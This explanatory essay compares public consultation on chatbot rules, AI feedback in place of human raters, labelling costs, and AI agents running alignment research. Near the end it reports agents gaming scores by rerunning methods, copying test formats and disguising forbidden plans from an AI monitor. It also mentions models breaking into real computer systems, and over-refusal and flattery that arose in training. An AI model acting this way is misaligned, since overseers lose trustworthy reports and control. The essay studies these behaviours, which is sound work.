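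The interviews are weak evidence about trust in general. The participants had volunteered, and the eight who dropped out did not take part in the final interviews. The researchers who built the algorithm also asked the questions, and there was no comparison group. One donor said he found the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. A company that collects opinions through a website would not have that advantage.

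### Public input to the rules for chatbots

Chatbot developers have tried consulting far more people in much less depth. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 US adults what rules a chatbot should follow. The two organisations used the answers to write a constitution, a list of principles that a model applies during training.

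The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants voted on these and on each other's statements, and could add their own after 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything offensive or impossible to put into practice. A program then sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions and multiplied the shares of each group that agreed with a statement:

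Score = (share agreeing in group A) × (share agreeing in group B)

Only statements that scored above about 0.72 went into the constitution. Suppose group A contains two-thirds of the voters. If 95% of group A and 70% of group B agree with a statement, it has 87% support overall but scores 0.67 and fails. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74 and is included. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The score protects the smaller group, but not people who are a minority in both groups, because the program uses only people's votes.

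About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. To see whether this mattered, Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution:

- The public's model showed less social bias in all nine areas tested, with a comparatively large difference for disability.
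- The two models did equally well in tests of language and mathematics.
- The public's model explained why the moon landing was real, while the other refused to answer.
- Its answers to political questions were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans' opinions, across the whole political spectrum.

The researchers think the model declined to give political opinions more often because the public, who had helped to design it, had asked for impartiality. People can therefore want a chatbot to answer differently from how they would answer themselves.

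Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how closely the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this. Raters who compared the models found a small difference in harmlessness, but the paper describes it inconsistently, so it is unclear which model they preferred.

OpenAI ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people before it revised its Model Spec in February 2025. In August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a larger effort. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 requests and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched people's about 80% of the time. That figure may be too high, because the model had already learned from human preference data. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual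 or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposals. After an internal review, it adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company changed its guidelines on political content. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. It also did not report testing whether the changes to the written rules affected a model's behavior. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* listed collective alignment as one of the ways of getting public feedback that the company was still investing in.

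| | Food charity | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 23 | 1,002 | About 1,000 |
| What they did | Trained and checked personal models | Voted on statements and added their own | Ranked answers and explained why |
| What their input changed | The weights in an algorithm | The principles behind an experimental model | The company's written rules |
| Who had the last word | A dispatcher, for each donation | The researchers, who edited the statements and set the cutoff | OpenAI's internal reviewers |

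OpenAI had a reason to keep the final decision, because participants judged each answer by itself, without having to consider what would happen if millions of people could get the same kind of answer. A person might reasonably accept one persuasive political message and still oppose a tool that mass-produces them. But an organisation that can always cite wider risks can also reject anything it finds inconvenient, and the public has no way to appeal.

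### Participation as unpaid work or decoration

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. They argue that developers should recognise participants' work as work, fit consultation to the people and place concerned, and make participation as justice genuine and long term. They doubt that the industry will do this, because companies want to extract what people know and reuse it everywhere, while good participation depends on local circumstances.

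Much of the human involvement in training is not recognized as work. ChatGPT's users provided a training signal without pay when they clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The food charity's participants were paid $10 an hour to design a policy, while raters who only compared Huang and colleagues' two models earned at least $15.50.

A company could also consult people just for show. It might survey 1,000 people, keep its existing rules and advertise them as the public's choice. This would resemble the humanwashing that Wilson and colleagues describe, and might be even more effective, since people who feel heard tend to be less critical. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Societal Resources* (2021) lists greater buy-in as a benefit of the food charity's method, but also asks whether learning from stakeholders' preferences could perpetuate injustice. If the participants had preferred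 recipients in wealthy areas, the vote would have made that preference look legitimate.

Supporters of participation can answer that designing without it is often worse. Lee and colleagues mention software in Boston that was meant to set fairer school starting times. The city abandoned it after protests, because the developers had overlooked things that mattered to the families. Asking the families might have exposed the problem before the software was finished. This is a good argument for consultation, but it does not show that a short survey is enough.

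Another answer is to give participants real power. Lee and colleagues distinguish direct participation, in which people's input goes straight into the algorithm, from mediated participation, in which the organisation decides what to do with it. OpenAI's survey was mediated. The charity's method was more direct, since the models voted on every donation, but the dispatcher could overrule them and the charity did not have to adopt the algorithm. *Power to the People?* (2022) gives the example of Turkopticon, a tool that depends less on an organisation's goodwill. It lets workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the site that supplied participants for several of the trust experiments, support one another and rate their employers.

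The food charity's participants clearly influenced the outcome, because their models determined the rankings. The objection applies more to who was missing, since nobody who depended on the donated food had a vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these people knew little about how donations worked and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff from recipient organisations represented their interests. All but one of the participants were white, and the average household income among those who reported it was $65,700.

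Lee and colleagues planned to include clients later, through targeted recruitment and by teaching them about the system. They acknowledged that clients may lack the time, email or phone service to take part. Paying clients properly and meeting them at the pantry would help. Clients would also need enough votes to affect the result, because under the study's weights one more person in the recipients' group would have had less than 3% of the total vote.

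## Replacing human raters with a model to save effort

The people who designed the food charity's algorithm each compared 40 to 50 pairs of recipients. Training a chatbot can take hundreds of thousands of comparisons, and having people make them all is slow and expensive. A developer can save much of this work with AI feedback, in which a language model makes judgements in place of a human rater. RLHF already uses a reward model to score answers, but that model learns from people's choices, whereas with AI feedback a language model makes those choices too.

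### How written principles replaced some of the raters

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, described how Anthropic trained a chatbot to refuse harmful requests without anyone labelling its answers as harmful. The researchers wrote 16 principles instead. In the first stage of training, the chatbot learned from its own corrections:

1. A chatbot that people had trained only to be helpful received a request meant to provoke a harmful answer, such as how to break into a neighbour's wifi. It usually complied.
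2. A program picked one of the principles at random and instructed the chatbot to criticise its answer and rewrite it. The program did this four times for each request.
3. The researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers, together with ordinary helpful answers so that it would remain useful.

The second stage was like RLHF with a different judge:

4. The new model wrote two answers to each harmful request.
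5. Another language model received both answers and a principle, such as to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The program recorded the probability that this model gave to each answer.
6. A reward model learned from these probabilities and from human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then continued as usual.

A probability contains more information than a plain choice because it shows when two answers are close. But when the judging model wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities were almost always close to 0% or 100%, and the chatbot trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% solved this.

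People still did much of the work:

| Judgement | Who made it |
|---|---|
| What counts as harmful | The researchers, in 16 principles |
| Which requests might provoke harm | Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 and a model wrote 140,335 |
| Which answer is less harmful | A model, in 182,831 comparisons |
| Which answer is more helpful | People, in 135,296 comparisons |
| Whether the finished chatbot is better | Crowdworkers, in about 18,400 comparisons |

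The new chatbot rarely gave evasive answers, and crowdworkers found it more harmless than one trained on human labels for harmfulness. However, the comparison was not entirely fair to the human labels. Anthropic had collected them by asking workers for the more harmless answer, which rewarded replies like "I can't answer that". In the final test, Anthropic told workers to prefer answers that explained the refusal, so some of the difference may come from the outdated instructions used for the human labels. This is also an argument for the method, because rewriting a principle takes minutes and the model can then relabel everything, while people would need to start again.

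Bai and colleagues also argued that principles make training easier to understand, because people can read a list of 16 principles but cannot summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels. The judging model still has to interpret the principles, though, and the researchers conceded that automation could obscure how decisions are made. The chatbot's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate or exaggerated, even when the rewritten answer was better, so they did not reliably show what was wrong.

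With too much training, the chatbot responded too harshly to harmful requests or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles seemed to help, but someone first had to read the answers and notice the problem.

### Are AI labels as good as human ones?

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made the direct comparison that Anthropic had not. They trained models in the same way on human labels and on AI labels, for three tasks: summarising posts from the website Reddit, giving helpful answers and giving harmless ones. A large Google model supplied the AI labels, and a much smaller one learned from them. Human raters then compared the results with a baseline, the small model before reinforcement learning:

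| | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the baseline's | 64% | 63% |
| Answers judged harmless (baseline 64%) | 76% | 88% |

Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant. When raters compared the two kinds of summary directly, they preferred each half the time. Both methods produced longer summaries than the baseline, and raters tend to like longer summaries. After a correction for length, the shares for summaries fell to 61% and 59%, so length explained some of both methods' success.

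The AI labels matched people's choices on summaries 78% of the time. Lee and colleagues considered this good because people agree with each other on such summaries only 73–77% of the time. But the AI's figure comes only from pairs where a person had felt confident about the choice, which are probably easier, while the human figure is for the dataset in general. The AI may therefore have done less well than the comparison suggests.

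The order in which the AI judges saw two summaries also biased their choices. When the researchers swapped the order, the largest model chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, nearly always the first. The smallest did so in 56% of cases, nearly always choosing the second. The researchers reduced the bias by asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the results. They could do this because they knew about the bias and could easily reverse the order.

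They estimated the cost of each label as follows:

- An AI label took two runs of the model, one for each order. Each run read about 830 tokens and wrote 61. At GPT-4's prices in September 2023, this came to about $0.06.
- A human label meant reading 304 words. At the prices of Google's labelling service, this came to about $0.67.

Labeling the 92,000 comparisons in the summary dataset would cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with human raters. These estimates leave out training the raters, the higher price of experts and setting up the AI. They also leave out the human evaluation, for which people gave about 18,000 ratings.

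These results are from 2023, and developers have since used AI judges for much more than choosing between two answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes their use in evaluating finished models and in scoring answers against written criteria where no automatic check exists. A statistical review with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats AI labels as a cheap but biased substitute for human ones and describes work on combining many AI labels with a small number of good human labels. For example, if an AI judge approves 60% of a large set of answers, but people approve only 52% of a random sample in which the judge also approved 60%, the developer can estimate that the judge's approval rate is about eight points too high.

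### What people are paid and how they work

Published pay for labelling varies widely, even among research projects on video. *ViClaim* (2025) paid its labellers, mostly students, 25 euros an hour to find claims in videos, and gave them workshops and continuing support. *AVSCap* (2026) paid five graduate students about $12 an hour to describe clips, which took 20 minutes each, so each description cost about $4. *CapRiCorn-1K* (2026) paid experienced multilingual workers $10 an hour and calls this "highly competitive". Employers, not workers, reported this pay and these conditions, and the rates are not a guide to what AI companies pay.

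*CapRiCorn-1K* paid workers by the hour so that they would have less reason to rush. Workers paid per label earn less per hour when items are difficult, which gives them a reason to guess.

Besides costing money, labelling harmful material exposes people to it. The crowdworkers who wrote requests for Anthropic tried to provoke harmful answers and then had to read them. Using a model to compare such answers spares people some of this exposure, a benefit not reflected in the price per label.

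Specialised work requires much more preparation. For *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted video descriptions detailed enough for film-makers. Describing even a five-second clip can take hundreds of words and more than ten minutes, and untrained workers often confuse a zoom with a moving camera. More than 600 people with experience of making films, games or similar content applied. They took six exams covering over 150 videos, and only the top 3% went on to a month of paid training. The best of them studied expert corrections of 100 descriptions before starting the real work.

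Training each person is a fixed cost. If it takes 160 hours at $12 an hour, it costs $1,920 per person. This adds about $0.38 to each description if the person produces 5,000 of them, but $3.84 if they leave after 500. High turnover can therefore make human labels expensive even when wages are low.

Cen and colleagues had a model, rather than an expert, draft each description. An expert explained what was wrong and how to fix it, the model rewrote the text, and a second expert checked the result. Workers earned bonuses for descriptions without errors, and reviewers for finding mistakes. Workers could also question the training answers and appeal against corrections, which gave them a way to object that the labeller in the hiring example lacked.

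The researchers then trained a model on criticisms from different sources and measured how often it scored a corrected description above the faulty draft. Guessing would give 50%:

| Source of the criticisms | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that had access to the video | 62.0% |
| An expert | 73.1% |
| An expert, with a second expert's check | 89.8% |

Checking the expert's work added more than replacing the AI with an expert did. The test favours the experts because the corrected descriptions came from the same project, but it still suggests that AI feedback is a poorer substitute for people when the judgement requires skills the AI lacks.

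### When a human label is worth its price

A developer can compare the extra price of a human label with the cost of the errors it prevents. The human label is worth buying if:

(m − h) × c > extra price

Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time, a person is wrong 4% of the time, and each error costs the developer $50. In 1,000 labels, the person makes 60 fewer errors, which saves $3,000. The developer should therefore be willing to pay up to $3 more per label for a person's work than for the model's.

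At the 2023 prices estimated by Lee and colleagues, a human label cost $0.61 more than an AI label. If the human label were about 6 percentage points less likely to be wrong, it would be worth buying if an error cost more than about $10. With the same gap in error rates, a $4 human description like those in *AVSCap* would be worth buying only if an error cost more than about $67, assuming the AI's description is almost free.

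Average error rates may not show where human labels are most useful. Suppose the model has low confidence on 200 of the 1,000 items and makes 80 of its 100 errors there. A person would make 20 errors on those 200 items and would do no better than the model on the other 800. Each human label on a low-confidence item then cuts the chance of a $50 error from 40% to 10%, saving $15 on average. The developer can buy labels for only those 200 items and prevent the same 60 errors as by buying labels for all 1,000. This is active learning again, and it still misses items on which the model is wrong with high confidence.

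The rule also treats every error as separate, although errors that follow a pattern do more damage in training. If three people each make mistakes 4% of the time, independently, a majority vote on a yes-or-no question is wrong only about 0.5% of the time. Asking one model three times doesn't help if it makes the same mistake each time. Lee and colleagues found that the AI's labels agreed less with people's choices when they generated 16 lines of reasoning for each comparison and averaged the results. People can also share a mistake, as the labellers in the hiring example did when they followed the same instruction. A developer can reduce that risk by choosing people with different backgrounds and letting them object, but a single AI judge applies its bias to every label.

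A random mistake in one label may have almost no effect on the trained model, so $50 would overstate its cost. If the labels consistently favour flattery or reject carers, training turns that pattern into behaviour that affects every user. The cost then depends on how many people use the model and what they use it for. Lee and colleagues warned that AI labels could pass on biases in this way. They considered trained human experts the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

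The developer also needs to know the error rates, which means paying people to check a sample. If the model's error rate is about 10%, checking 500 random labels estimates it with a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. At $0.67 a label, that would cost $335. People have to repeat the check as the model and its tasks change, so a developer who stops buying human labels altogether will soon be relying on an outdated estimate. For matters of taste, there may be no correct answer to check against, only the opinions of the people the developer chose.

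The formula omits the value of having an accountable person. An investigator can ask a labeller why she rejected an application and what her instructions were. A model can produce an explanation, but it cannot bear consequences for the decision. This benefit is smaller when the labeller had no authority, since she would then be a "moral crumple zone", blamed for something she did not control. It may be more useful to identify who wrote the principles and approved the AI judge. Responsibility is easier to trace through 16 signed principles than through 100,000 anonymous labels.

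Finally, the rule makes human labels look like better value when workers are paid less. Halving wages does not improve the labels, and may make them worse if skilled workers leave.

### AI agents that do alignment research

AI can also replace people in deciding how to train a model. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) compared agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 with human safety researchers. The agents tried to correct ten faults in small language models, including flattery, deception and complying with requests designed to get around safety rules.

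For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and submitted its code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result. The agents then shared their results and tried again. The score was how much of the gap between the original model's performance and a perfect result the method had closed. For example, raising a test result from 60% to 90% closes three-quarters of the gap.

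The human comparison group was 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety. They had up to eight hours to develop a method and submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the humans. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results.

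This result is less decisive than it sounds because the human researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each fault. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat it as a direct comparison. They also acknowledge that picking the highest of many uncertain scores exaggerates performance. If 150 methods all had a true score of 50, but random variation gave their measured scores a standard deviation of 5, the best would probably score about 63.

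In one example from Anthropic's summary of the study, deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%. But the 85% is an average of the best results from several runs, while the 20% is an average of six people's proposals. According to the same summary, Claude's best method was only 20% ahead of the best human proposal.

The improvements appear to be real. For every fault, the leading method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen, and the selected methods worked on larger models. The evidence that the agents preserved the models' other abilities is weaker. A check rejected any method that caused a statistically significant loss, but it could miss losses of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. The models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five. No single drop was statistically significant,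 but a drop in all ten cases is unlikely to be due to chance.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in Claude usage fees, compared with $150 for a human researcher. At those rates, running five agents for 48 hours costs $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The $4 does not include the cost of training and testing the small models, or of the human work to prepare the tests. People inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each test before accepting it.

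A monitor found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which produced a method that the study reported. In 26 cases, an agent reran the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In others, agents copied the format of a test or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The monitor and the agents were both based on Claude Opus 4.8, so they may share blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because this model's intentions still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

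In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt had closed 65% of the gap using about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

These experiments support using AI researchers for faults that people already know how to measure. Agents that improve scores cannot work on faults that are too new or too rare to have a test. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

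### From labelling to writing principles and auditing

There is a good case for moving people from labelling to writing principles and auditing results. A principle affects every comparison that the AI judge makes with it, while a rater usually affects only one comparison at a time. Auditors can also look across many answers for patterns that a rater who sees one pair at a time will miss.

The main objection is that people who stop reading a model's answers may miss its faults. People found the stock phrases in Anthropic's early chatbot, and the odd remarks that revealed a later model's bad habits, by reading what the models wrote. No principle or test written in advance would have covered them.

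Audits are only a partial substitute, because auditors have to decide what to look for. Anthropic added a test for behaviour that earlier audits had missed, but only after its models had broken into real computer systems. The test gives a model a hacking exercise that it cannot solve within the permitted limits. The company admits that it is still difficult to reliably find the most worrying behaviour before release.

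But keeping all the raters would not solve this problem either. In April 2025, training on users' clicks made ChatGPT more flattering, and nobody could tell from the clicks because users had no way to explain what was wrong by clicking. Paid raters would have the same difficulty if they could only choose between two answers. People need to read whole conversations and be able to report faults that nobody has asked them about.

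Reading a random sample of conversations takes less time than labelling all of them. If a fault appears in 1% of conversations, someone who reads 300 at random has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At two minutes each, that takes ten hours. If the fault appears in only one conversation in 10,000, the chance is about 3%, so random reading cannot replace a deliberate search for rare dangers. Readers may also see a fault without recognising it, particularly in technical work they don't understand.

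The people who write the principles should do some of this reading themselves. They could label a few hundred random cases before seeing the AI judge's answers, then examine every disagreement. Some disagreements will come from mistakes, either the judge's or their own. Others will show that a principle is unclear, and its author can fix it before the judge applies it another 100,000 times.
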